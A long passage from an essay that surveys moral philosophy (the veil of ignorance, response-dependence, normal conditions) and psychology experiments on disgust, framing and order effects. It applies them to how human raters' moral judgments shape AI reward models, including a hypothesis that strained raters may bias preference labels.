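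Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six people, so they had a five in six chance of being saved by the push. They said what they would want to happen, then whether pushing the man is morally acceptable. They were more likely to find it acceptable than people who had not done the exercise. The researchers found similar shifts towards helping more people in a medical dilemma, a real choice between charities and a question about self-driving cars. Further tests suggested that simply thinking about probabilities, or taking other people's perspectives, did not explain the effect.

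In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. In one version, each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three computer-controlled players, and some players had much poorer land than others. The assistant could either increase the group's total harvest or give priority to whoever was worst off. Participants who didn't know which land they would get chose to help the worst off more often than those who knew. They also mentioned fairness more often in explaining their choice, and were more likely to keep to it once they learned their position.

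The veil made people favour the greatest benefit in one project and the person with the least in the other. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the veil doesn't settle how to combine people's interests once everyone's interests count. Smith's spectator might reject the majority's answer in the footbridge case, since he would also share the resentment of the man who was pushed.

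The veil of ignorance mainly prevents people from favouring their own position. It also encourages them to give weight to all the positions included in the exercise, since they might end up in any of them. It does not correct a prejudice that leaves someone out of the exercise. A slaveholder behind the veil would judge differently if he thought he might turn out to be a slave, but he would consider that possibility only if whoever designed the exercise had included slaves.

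A developer could apply the veil to the nurse's lie by telling raters that they might be the father, the daughter, the nurse or a future patient who needs to trust the ward. Leaving out the future patient would probably make the lie look better. A rater who imagines that she might be the father will usually go by her own wishes. If she would prefer comfort, she has no reason under the veil to imagine being a man who had always preferred the truth.

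### Whether anyone can judge from nowhere

Arzberger and colleagues doubt that raters should aim for impartiality. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" and on feminist philosophers who argue that people always know things from some social position. They argue that when a project treats its labels as neutral, the views of the largest or most audible group are taken for everyone's, and no one can tell from the trained model who disagreed or why.

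They tried an alternative, which they call reflexive annotating, with 30 workers from Prolific. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced their judgment, and explained why. This took 32 minutes on average, and five workers later gave hour-long interviews.

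The explanations revealed differences that a rating alone would hide. One Black woman wrote that the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin, while a white woman thought it meant she wasn't pretty enough. Some workers relied on experience and others on imagination, including a man who had never faced discrimination in hiring but said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had. Some found the exercise painful, and a few wrote almost nothing.

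Several workers identified things they were likely to miss, such as the difficulties of disabled people. One woman rated the job advertisement "very fair" and then realized that requiring native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly. Every worker did the exercise, so the study can't show whether reflecting on identity prompted such changes or whether a second reading would have been enough. The researchers had also put many cues about fairness in both texts, and nearly all the participants were English speakers.

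A defender of impartiality can accept most of this, since each of us builds Smith's spectator from experience of particular people. The woman who changed her mind about the job advertisement did roughly what Smith recommends when she considered applicants unlike herself. Saying that she had overlooked them implies that a less partial judgment was possible. The defender can also argue that we should worry about the largest group's views passing for everyone's only if the people left out deserve equal weight.

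This reply supports impartiality as an aim, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell when they have reached it. A rater may feel neutral because most people around her share her assumptions. Arzberger and colleagues would therefore record each rater's perspective alongside the label, so that others can examine it. Such a record could help reveal the prejudices of a society's spectator, which a rater without a personal stake has little occasion to notice in herself. Someone still has to decide which differences to correct. The two women who disagreed about "flawless fairness" both explained themselves honestly, but their explanations don't settle whether the advertisement was fair.

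## Response-dependence and normal conditions

Two shoppers who disagree about a coat's colour can take it into daylight and look again. If it looks red there to people with ordinary eyesight, it is red, and whoever saw brown under the shop's lamps was mistaken. The two women who disagreed about "flawless fairness" had no agreed conditions for rechecking their judgments, and a theory that explains wrongness the way we explain colour must specify those conditions.

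### What carries over from colour

John Locke described colours, sounds and tastes as powers that objects have to produce sensations in us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, Hume compared vice and virtue to such qualities, though he sometimes wrote as if they existed only in the mind. On Locke's view the power belongs to the object, so a coat in a dark cupboard is still red because it would look red if someone took it out. Similarly, an unseen act of cruelty can be wrong because suitable people would disapprove if they knew of it.

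On the colour account, as on Firth's theory, a property depends on our responses, but any of us can be mistaken about it. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, considers this the main attraction of such theories, which also avoid mysterious moral facts and allow a whole society to be wrong.

Other features of colour don't carry over to moral judgement. An optician can find out who has normal colour vision by asking people to tell samples apart, without first settling what colour the coat is. Nobody has a comparable test for moral judges that avoids moral questions. We also give one another reasons for our moral views, whereas reasons can't make a colour-blind man see red. The daughter, for example, can tell the colleague that her father always wanted the truth.

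Millgram, in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, raises a stranger difficulty. Paint can turn a red door green by coming between the door and the people who look at it. If wrongness were like colour, we could presumably change it similarly. Suppose a hospital starts calling lies to the dying "comfort statements", and staff who used to disapprove of them stop. Few people would think the new name had made the lies acceptable. A defender of the analogy can answer that the name is more like bad lighting than like paint, since it stops people from seeing the act properly. But this assumes we already know which conditions are normal.

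### Causing disapproval and meriting it

Some theories describe the responses and conditions in purely psychological terms. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) says that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. His ideal condition is imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining as fully as possible what it would be like for the thing to be real. Someone judging the nurse's lie would have to imagine both the father's relief and the daughter's discovery after the funeral. Firth's theory demands more, because the judge would also have to imagine everything else in the world.

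Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that Lewis has captured what we ordinarily mean by value. Someone may care a great deal about keeping her home spotless, know exactly what a spotless home is like, and still doubt that it is worth much. Lewis anticipated such cases and asked critics to describe in detail some specific thing that is a value although we are not disposed to value it, or that we are disposed to value although it is not a value. He said that he couldn't imagine how the story would go. The householder seems to be at least the start of such a story. A similar case for disapproval is a man raised to find dancing shameful who still recoils from it years after deciding that it harms nobody.

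The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends another descriptive version, based on the emotions people actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Prinz thinks blame consists of different emotions in different cases, such as disgust when other people violate what we take to be the natural order and shame when we do so ourselves. He also argues that lying, hoarding, polluting and molesting have nothing in common except that we frown on them. If he is right, no other shared feature makes them wrong. A critic could reply that most of these acts harm or take advantage of someone.

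Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, describes McDowell's version of sensibility theory as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents. McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, argues that a purely psychological description of the response may not be enough. We can understand nausea without the idea of something nauseating. But people laugh from embarrassment as well as amusement, and to pick out the amused laughter we may have to say that it comes from finding something funny, which uses the idea we hoped to explain. McDowell suggests that in such cases the feature and the feeling are like siblings, in that neither explains the other.

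McDowell thinks talk of moral truth makes sense only if we can rank people's sensibilities by the reasons behind them, and so distinguish someone who changed her mind for a good reason from someone who gave in to manipulation. He thinks we can draw such distinctions from within our moral practice, as a person with a developed sense of humour can explain why one joke is better than another. His account doesn't require a morally neutral description of good judges, but it gives a developer no way to choose raters without taking sides on moral questions.

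Even when we ask what an act merits, reasons of the wrong kind can distract us. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argue that philosophers often commit the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion does not fit its object from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. A review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even if there are moral reasons not to be amused by it. Yao describes this as the distinction between an emotion's moral propriety and its accuracy in representing its object.

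Someone might think it heartless to be angry with a nurse for lying at the end of a double shift. That is a good reason to restrain the anger, but it doesn't show that the lie was acceptable. We can separate reasons that concern the lie from reasons that concern what our anger would do to the nurse. This distinction is harder to draw for disapproval than for amusement, because whether an act merits disapproval is itself a moral question. D'Arms and Jacobson restrict their theory to what they call the sentimentalist values, and Berker (2025) asks why in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*

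### When "normal" means "correct"

A theorist can make a response-dependent account of any property true by stipulating conditions that guarantee the right responses. Vallentyne's example is squareness, with imagined beings who, in suitable conditions, perceive all and only square things as square. A thing is square if and only if these beings would perceive it as square in those conditions. This statement is true, but it doesn't show that squareness depends on anyone's perception, and it doesn't help us find out which things are square.

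The same thing happens if normal conditions for moral judgment are whatever conditions lead people to the right verdict. The daughter would say that anyone who excuses the lie is not in normal conditions, and the colleague would say the same of anyone who condemns it. To avoid this, *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* (Dohrn, 2018) requires us to specify the conditions without presupposing which acts are wrong. Vallentyne suggests that the responders should be beings who actually exist, or even actual humans.

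Not every theorist accepts such limits. Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis, says that an act is right for someone if she would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with the principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. One of his examples is a principle of limited altruism, on which relieving another person's pain is desirable, other things being equal. Smith acknowledges that if no such principles were valid, nothing would be right, so the theory isn't empty. But we couldn't use it to identify good judges of a disputed case without first knowing which principles are valid, and that may be what the dispute is about.

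### Three senses of "normal"

If "normal" can't simply mean "correct", it might mean statistically usual, working properly, or meeting a list of conditions the theorist writes down. We can test each proposal on two cases. One is a town where people torment captives for entertainment and nearly everyone enjoys it. The other is a severely depressed rater who sees almost everything people do as selfish, including the nurse's lie.

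If "normal" means statistically typical, the townspeople are normal in their town, so tormenting captives is not wrong there. A theorist can widen the population to all of humanity, but the result then depends on how many people share the town's tastes. When most people accepted slavery, the few who condemned it would have been abnormal judges. The statistical sense excludes the depressed rater only because she is in a minority, and in a group where most people were as depressed as she is, the cheerful ones would be abnormal.

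Proper functioning seems closer to what we mean when we talk about eyesight. Short sight would be a defect even if most people had it, because short-sighted eyes don't do what eyes are for. Dohrn explains sweetness this way, as what people taste when their taste buds work properly in their proper environment. But what moral feelings are for is much less clear. McDowell reports that Simon Blackburn seems to tie the function of ethical thought to goods such as social order and cooperation. A town that torments captives may be orderly, and its citizens may cooperate well, partly because they enjoy the torment together. If we say instead that moral feelings are for detecting wrongness, we face the same problem as with the squareness detectors.

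The depressed rater is also a harder case for proper functioning than she first appears. Her memory and reasoning may work well, and she may be able to tell that the nurse deceived the father. Her fault seems to be that she disapproves too much. To know how much is too much, we must either compare her with other people, which returns us to statistics, or judge morally how much disapproval the acts deserve. The grieving daughter would count as functioning properly, since grief after a father's death is not a malfunction.

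Dohrn combines proper functioning with a list of conditions, which he calls highly tentative. The judge should know the facts, and neither further information nor further reflection should alter her verdict. She should have no psychiatric disorder, and her cognitive capacities should function normally. Her verdict should not depend on how closely she is involved, for instance whether she knows the victim.

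This list handles the town better. Many of the townspeople would probably fail the last condition, because people who enjoy watching a stranger suffer would object if the victim were their own brother. Their verdict would lack authority, though the condition doesn't settle whether they should feel more for strangers or less for their brothers. A few townspeople might enjoy anyone's suffering, know all about it, and never change their minds on reflection. Dohrn could exclude them by requiring judges to be kind, but he rejects writing moral standards into the list "by hand". Firth faced the same choice, and he required his observer to be normal in other respects but did not require kindness.

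The list excludes the depressed rater from judging any case, however mild her illness. This rule is simple to apply but seems too broad, because she may be a better judge than most of how a doctor should speak to a depressed patient. Excluding only the verdicts that her illness distorts would be more accurate, but someone would need a way to identify them.

Sensibility theorists would say that the captives' suffering does not merit enjoyment, however many people enjoy it. *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and ‘Des Cannibales’* quotes Wiggins denying that every code of conduct people might invent would count as a morality, or that one is as good as another. The sensibility theorists' answer about the town is right, but it relies on moral argument rather than a definition of normal judges.

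### If our sentiments were different

If wrongness depends on our sentiments as sweetness depends on our taste, cruelty would stop being wrong if everyone, not just one town, came to enjoy it. Dohrn points out that most of us agree that brownies would not be sweet if our taste were different, but not that torturing people for pleasure might be permissible if our feelings about it were different.

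He supports this with studies of children. Children tend to say that it is all right for a boy to wear a dress to school if a teacher allows it, but that hitting another child is wrong even if a teacher allows it. The studies show that children don't think a teacher's permission can make hitting acceptable, but not what children would say if everybody's feelings about hitting changed.

Blackburn replies that someone who says kicking dogs would be fine if we felt differently is making a moral claim, that our reaction makes it wrong. He considers that claim absurd, because the dog's pain makes it wrong. Dohrn agrees that the pain makes it wrong but thinks this doesn't show that wrongness is independent of our reactions. We could equally say that sugar, and not our reaction, makes brownies sweet, yet their sweetness does seem to depend on our taste.

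Dohrn's own solution fixes the standard to the sentiments we actually have. Put in terms of disapproval, the ordinary version of response-dependence reads:

*In any possible situation, an act is wrong if and only if the people in that situation would disapprove of it in normal conditions.*

The fixed version reads:

*In any possible situation, an act is wrong if and only if it has features that we, as we actually are, would disapprove of in normal conditions.*

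The ordinary version implies that cruelty is permissible in a world whose inhabitants would approve of it even in normal conditions. On the fixed version, cruelty is wrong there too, because it has the features we disapprove of here. Dohrn takes the idea from Stephen Yablo, whose example is the word "oval". We call a shape oval because it strikes us as egg-shaped. But if our eyesight changed so that eggs looked square to us, they would still be oval, because their geometry would be the same.

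Vallentyne objects that a theory with a fixed standard is no longer about responses. We use the fact that water fills our rivers to pick out a substance, H₂O, and that substance would be water even if the rivers held something else. Similarly, we use our disapproval to pick out certain features of acts, and wrongness is having those features. Dohrn welcomes this result. He holds that we feel an act to be wrong because it is wrong, and that our emotions only lead us to notice and care about features that would otherwise seem unrelated. But those who hold the constitutive reading cannot accept this without giving up their claim that disapproval makes acts wrong.

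The people in the cruel world could also fix the standard to their own sentiments and call us depraved. Lewis was uneasy about his own theory for a related reason. He said it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different.

The fixed version also does not help when actual people disagree. It appeals to what "we" disapprove of, and "we" includes both the daughter and the colleague. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) identifies this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for such theories. As with Firth's observers, an act on which suitable judges disagree would be neither permissible nor impermissible. Vallentyne thinks this is tolerable if such acts are few.

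A reward model resembles the fixed version in one respect. Its scores reflect the preferences of the people who labelled its training data, and later changes in public feeling don't change the scores until the developer retrains it. This is a safeguard if the public becomes crueller, but it also preserves the original raters' mistakes even if people later come to judge more wisely.

### Usual conditions and the irrelevant-factor test

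A paid rater often works through a queue of outputs, for a fixed sum per task, under instructions a company has written. These conditions are statistically normal for rating, but in the theory, conditions are normal only if people's responses in them show whether an act is wrong. Raters' conditions might be good enough for many questions, as shop lighting is good enough for telling black from white, but a developer can't infer this from how common those conditions are.

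It would be hard to check rating work against a complete account of normal conditions, since none of the three proposals provides one that everyone could accept. A more limited check is available. Vallentyne says that a plausible theory must count only reactions to the act itself, and not random reactions or reactions to the judge's surroundings. This suggests a test:

*A verdict on a case should not change when we change only a factor that has no bearing on the case.*

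To apply it, a developer could ask 400 raters to compare the same two answers about the nurse's lie, randomly assigning half to do so at the start of a shift and half at the end. Suppose 70% of the fresh raters prefer answer A, which condemns the lie, but only 55% of the tired ones do. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of 200. The time of the rating has no bearing on whether the nurse did wrong, so at least some of the labels depend on something other than the case. Experimenters have tested the effects of mood, question wording and question order in this way.

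This test requires the developer to decide in advance that the factor is irrelevant, unlike the test with the patient waiting for the bed. That decision is also a moral judgment, but usually a much easier one than the verdict itself. The daughter and the colleague can't agree about the lie, but they would surely agree that the time of day doesn't make it worse.

A failed test doesn't show which group judged better, since the tired raters may have been careless or the fresh ones too quick to condemn. Judges can also pass the test without being qualified, because the townspeople who enjoy anyone's suffering would give the same verdict at any hour, and so might a depressed rater whose mood stays low. If she recovers, the developer can ask her about the same cases again and see which of her verdicts have changed.

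## Incidental emotion

A healthy rater can also bring to a case a feeling that it did not cause. She may have quarrelled with her landlord that morning, or her room may smell of the bins outside. If she then judges the nurse's lie more harshly than she otherwise would, part of her disapproval comes from the quarrel or the smell. Psychologists call such a feeling incidental. A feeling is integral if the case itself causes it, such as the rater's pity when she pictures the father asking about his son.

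Philosophers who tie wrongness to feeling can still reject incidental emotion, because their theories concern responses to the act. Hume's spectator shares the feelings of the people around the nurse, and Smith's imagines standing at the bedside. Neither exercise involves the smell of the bins. In the same way, a restaurant critic who relies on her palate can put off a review when she has a cold. Sensibility theorists can add that a bad smell in the rater's room is no reason to think the lie merits disapproval.

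The distinction between integral and incidental emotion concerns where a feeling comes from, and an integral feeling can still lead to a bad judgment. If the father's accent irritates the rater, her irritation comes from the case, but the accent is irrelevant to the lie. The daughter's grief is harder to classify because it comes from her father's death rather than from the lie about his son. A developer who removed all incidental emotion would still have to deal with prejudice and partiality.

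### Smells, dirty desks and a bitter drink

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, separate three claims about disgust. The first, which concerns integral emotion, is that judging an act wrong can make us feel disgusted. The second is that disgust from another source can make us judge a wrong act more harshly. The third is that such disgust can make us condemn an act we would otherwise find innocent. Either of the last two, if true, would be a problem for anyone who collects moral ratings.

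Psychologists chose disgust for these tests because people can feel it when nobody has done anything wrong, for example when they see rotting food. Anger usually involves the thought that someone has done something wrong, so it is harder to tell whether the feeling or the thought has changed a person's verdict.

Simone Schnall and her colleagues reported four experiments in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). They disgusted participants with a novelty "fart spray", a filthy desk, a writing task about a disgusting memory, or a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. The disgusted participants judged a series of acts more harshly than the control groups did. With the desk, the memory and the film, this happened only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

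In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal tonic, a sweet fruit punch or water, then asked them to rate how wrong six acts were, including a politician taking bribes and a man cooking and eating his dead dog. Those who drank the tonic gave much harsher ratings. Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, was 1.09 for tonic against water and 1.22 for tonic against punch. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.09 means that a randomly chosen tonic drinker would be harsher than a randomly chosen water drinker about 78% of the time. But only 15 of the people in the analysis had drunk the tonic, so the true difference could have been much smaller.

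### How the effect shrank

Landy and Goodwin pooled 50 experiments on the second claim, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was *d* = 0.11, which means a disgusted person would judge more harshly than someone who wasn't disgusted about 53% of the time. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Among the published experiments, the less precise ones tended to find larger effects, as we would expect if small studies that found nothing were less likely to be published. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction for such missing studies, the estimate fell to -0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.12 to 0.10. The correction relies on assumptions about the missing results, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the unpublished experiments also suggest an effect near zero.

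They consider even 0.11 an upper bound, because people at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who seated them there. Their harsher ratings might come from moral disapproval of the experimenter instead of disgust. The distinction matters for a theory of disgust but hardly at all for a developer, since neither disgust at the desk nor annoyance with the experimenter has any bearing on the nurse's lie.

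Disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than disgusting pictures or memories, and the bitter tonic had one of the largest. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues therefore repeated the tonic experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies at eight universities. People did find the tonic disgusting, rating it 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.36 for water. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.65 after the tonic, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after the punch.

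The punch drinkers were slightly harsher than the tonic drinkers, who should have been the harshest if disgust made people harsher. One of the analyses found a reliable difference between tonic and water but none between tonic and punch, so any real effect may have more to do with strong taste than with disgust. Ghelfi and colleagues concluded that both differences were within 0.30 of zero, which rules out an effect close to the size of the original but not one as small as 0.11.

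The original experiment found its clearest effect among political conservatives. The replication compared only 142 conservatives, too few to rule out an effect of 0.30. Their ratings followed the same order, with punch drinkers judging most harshly.

Newer experiments have mostly found that disgust has no effect. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports tests of 87 people who judged innocent acts and another 510 who judged both innocent and wrong ones. The results favoured the hypothesis that disgust does not affect judgments of either kind of act. This counts against the third claim, for which Landy and Goodwin had found weak support in 13 experiments. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2021) reports replications of three studies of a related claim, that disgust makes people behave worse themselves. These also showed no effect, among 1,239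 participants.

Landy's review *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) still treats the debate as open, partly because experiments on passing disgust are only one kind of evidence. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust in general and how harshly they judge. The corresponding figure for Landy and Goodwin's experiments is 0.06. A correlation does not show that being easily disgusted makes people harsh, because harsh judges may notice more to be disgusted by, and conservatism may contribute to both. If a rater's general sensitivity to disgust does affect her labels, the effect will remain after her mood passes.

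There is less evidence on other moods. Landy and Goodwin describe one study in which an irritating sound made people harsher about harm and unfairness but not about sexual or bodily taboos, and another in which several arousing emotions had the same effect as disgust. Both predate the drink replication, and small early studies had greatly overstated the effect of disgust, so we should be cautious about these results too. Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan, who preregistered their analysis, tried to make people angry or disgusted but succeeded only with anger. It did not change how far people saw their political attitudes as moral convictions, though that is a different question from how severely people judge an act.

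On present evidence, a brief feeling of disgust probably changes moral judgments by no more than about a tenth of the usual spread between people, and perhaps not at all. A tenth would be between one and two points on the 100-point scale that Ghelfi and colleagues used.

Some psychologists had used the early experiments to argue that emotion drives moral judgment, and that argument is now much weaker. Experiments with smells and drinks don't test integral emotion, though, so pity for the father might still drive a verdict on the lie. The failed replications are good news for anyone who wants to rely on people's reactions, because verdicts that stay the same in a smelly room pass the irrelevant-factor test, at least for smells.

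### Raters who work under strain

The participants in these experiments felt disgusted for a few minutes, but a labeling job can last for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing or stressful work may change which answers raters prefer. They start from the Bradley–Terry model but let each answer's score depend on the rater's state *s*, which includes her feelings and her attention:

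$$P_s(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(s) - r_B(s))}}$$

The same rater may therefore have a 50% chance of preferring answer A when she is rested and a 35% chance when she is worn out. The reward model has no record of her state. It learns from the average over all the states in which people produced the labels:

$$\bar{P}(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[P_s(A \succ B)\right]$$

If some states make raters favour A and others make them favour B, the effects tend to cancel out. They don't if one state is common and always pushes the same way. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers an answer, *f* the fraction of labels that come from strained raters, and *δ* the amount by which strain changes the probability. The average is then

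$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour answers that acknowledge a person's feelings at once, offer unconditional support and put off practical advice. When the nurse asks whether she did wrong, such raters might prefer answer B, which excuses the lie. Suppose unstrained raters are evenly split, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing B by 0.15. The overall probability of choosing B is then 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.53. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of 0.53 more precise but would not remove the effect of strain.

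A reward model that fits this figure exactly will score B about 0.12 higher than A, instead of scoring them equally. The effect can grow when the language model is trained on those scores. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. If *λ* is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of B over A by *e*<sup>0.12/*λ*</sup>, which more than triples them when *λ* is 0.1.

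Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem if they were all under the same strain. Testing the reward model on labels it has not seen would not reveal it either if those labels came from the same people.

All of this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of *f* and *δ* to illustrate the arithmetic and have not measured a shift in any rater's preferences. The strain they document comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where people have sorted large amounts of violent and abusive material with little psychological support. They acknowledge that direct evidence about people who rank answers is much scarcer. Strain could carry over if the same workers do both jobs, but public sources rarely show whether they do.

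Preference work can also be distressing in itself when the prompts concern suicide or abuse. Anthropic's harmlessness raters, for instance, may have encountered such material while trying to provoke harmful responses from its model. This could have caused strain, but the example does not show that those raters suffered from it or that it changed their labels.

The proposed audit tests finished models for traces of strain among their raters. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, and measures whether unconditional reassurance is concentrated in replies to distressed people. The planned pilot compares three successive versions of Tulu 3, a publicly available model. Even a clear result would not show that tired raters were responsible, because a company may want a warm chatbot. GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for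 Tulu 3, so any excess reassurance might have come from GPT-4o's tendencies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, though, that strained human raters could have helped to form those tendencies earlier.

Companies could test the hypothesis more directly by checking their own records to see whether raters come to prefer reassuring answers as they see more distressing material. A better test would be an experiment that randomly assigns raters to distressing or neutral prompts for several weeks and then gives both groups the same pairs of answers. It would need careful ethical review because it might harm participants.

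A difference between the groups would still need interpreting. A rater who has read 200 messages from bereaved people may start to prefer gentle answers because she is exhausted or because she has learned what bereaved people need, and her labels would change in the same direction either way. In the formula, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the preference of an unstrained rater, but an unstrained rater who has never thought hard about grief may be a worse judge. Firth's observer, after all, has to imagine other people's suffering vividly. Retesting the experienced raters after a month's rest would help separate the two explanations, because exhaustion should fade faster than knowledge.

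### How much of this reaches the labels

By the same formula, if raters are otherwise evenly split, an effect of *d* = 0.11 would move about 4 in every 100 disgusted raters towards the answer that condemns the lie. If one label in ten came from a disgusted rater, the overall share condemning the lie would rise from 50% to about 50.4%. Averaging would not remove this shift, because disgust supposedly makes people only harsher, not milder, but the shift is tiny compared with the ordinary disagreement among raters such as OpenAI's. A developer has little reason to spend money on protecting labels from passing disgust.

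The disgust experiments didn't test anything like months of reading about abuse, so we can't conclude from them that lasting strain is equally harmless. A whole team may work through the same distressing queue, so *f* could be close to 1. If strain then raised the probability of choosing B by 0.15, an even split would become 65% to 35%, though strain might also have no effect. Until someone measures *δ*, a developer can record what each rater has recently read and how long she has worked, so that a shift would at least be visible. Moving people off such material after a few weeks would probably reduce *f*, and it would be worth doing for the raters' sake even if their labels never changed.

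## Framing and order effects

The wording of a question, or the case a rater judged just before it, can change her verdict much more than a bad smell can. A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to different descriptions of the same options. An order effect occurs when people's verdict on a case depends on which cases they judged before it.

The usual example of framing is a choice between two programs for fighting a disease that will probably kill 800 people. One group reads that program A will save 200 people, and that program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. A second group reads that 600 people will die under program A, and that under program B there is a one in four chance that nobody will die and a three in four chance that all 800 will. The programs are the same in both versions, and each saves 200 people on average,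 but people tend to prefer A when they read about lives saved and B when they read about deaths.

The usual example of an order effect uses two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path. Most people think Push is worse, but those who judge Push first then judge Switch more harshly than people who start with Switch.

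Both effects look like failures of the irrelevant-factor test, since neither the officials' duty nor the wrongness of diverting the boxcar seems to depend on how we word the question or when we ask it. They also make it harder to say what normal conditions are. Daylight is the normal condition for checking a coat's colour, but "200 will be saved" is no more normal a description than "600 will die".

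### What happens when philosophers answer

Psychologists call the difference in the disease case valence framing, because one description mentions good outcomes and the other bad ones. McDonald, Graves and colleagues pooled studies of it in a 2021 meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They note that people have cited such effects as reasons to doubt that moral judgments are reliable. Some philosophers replied that the early experiments had tested almost only lay people and that experts might do better, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

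Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of scenarios affects the moral judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios included sacrifices like Switch and Push, pairs that contrast harming with failing to help, and pairs in which the same careless act turns out harmless or fatal. Order affected the judgments of all three groups about equally.

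Their second study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), was a more favorable test of expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

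| Case | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Size of the difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The average verdict on Switch moved from slightly good to slightly bad. This effect is more than five times the *d* of 0.11 that Landy and Goodwin found for disgust before they corrected for missing studies. The philosophers were no less affected than the other academics, although the study was large enough to detect a small difference.

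The framing effect was even larger. When the first question of this type described deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky program, compared with 32% when it described lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

Philosophers who said they were experts on these cases, or had held a settled opinion on them before the study, did no better. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% did so when it came second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so chance could explain why they seemed more affected, but nothing suggests that they were less affected. A company that hired ethicists as raters would therefore still have to control the wording and order of its questions.

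*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that order changes verdicts only when people judge a normally acceptable act right after an unacceptable one. The large shift in Switch fits this proposal, but the smaller shifts in Push and Drop suggest that order also has some effect outside these conditions.

If the proposal is roughly right, a rater working through a queue who has just read about a doctor who lied to hide his own mistake may judge the nurse's merciful lie more harshly. Reading about the nurse first would probably have changed her view of the doctor much less.

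### The same person a week later

These experiments mostly compare different groups, so they don't show how often one person would contradict herself. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and then to judge them again six to eight days later. They kept the order the same and changed only the characters' names, to make the cases harder to recognize.

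On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a dilemma, and 14% moved from one side of the seven-point scale to the other. The share who switched sides ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, similar to other tests of moral judgment. Just over half the participants switched sides on at least one of the six dilemmas, so the changes did not come from a few careless people.

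When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had changed a verdict before were more likely than others to change it again. We wouldn't expect this if they had found a convincing argument, and only 16% said that thinking or talking about the cases had changed their mind about any of them. The changes would not be a concern if participants had made them for good reasons.

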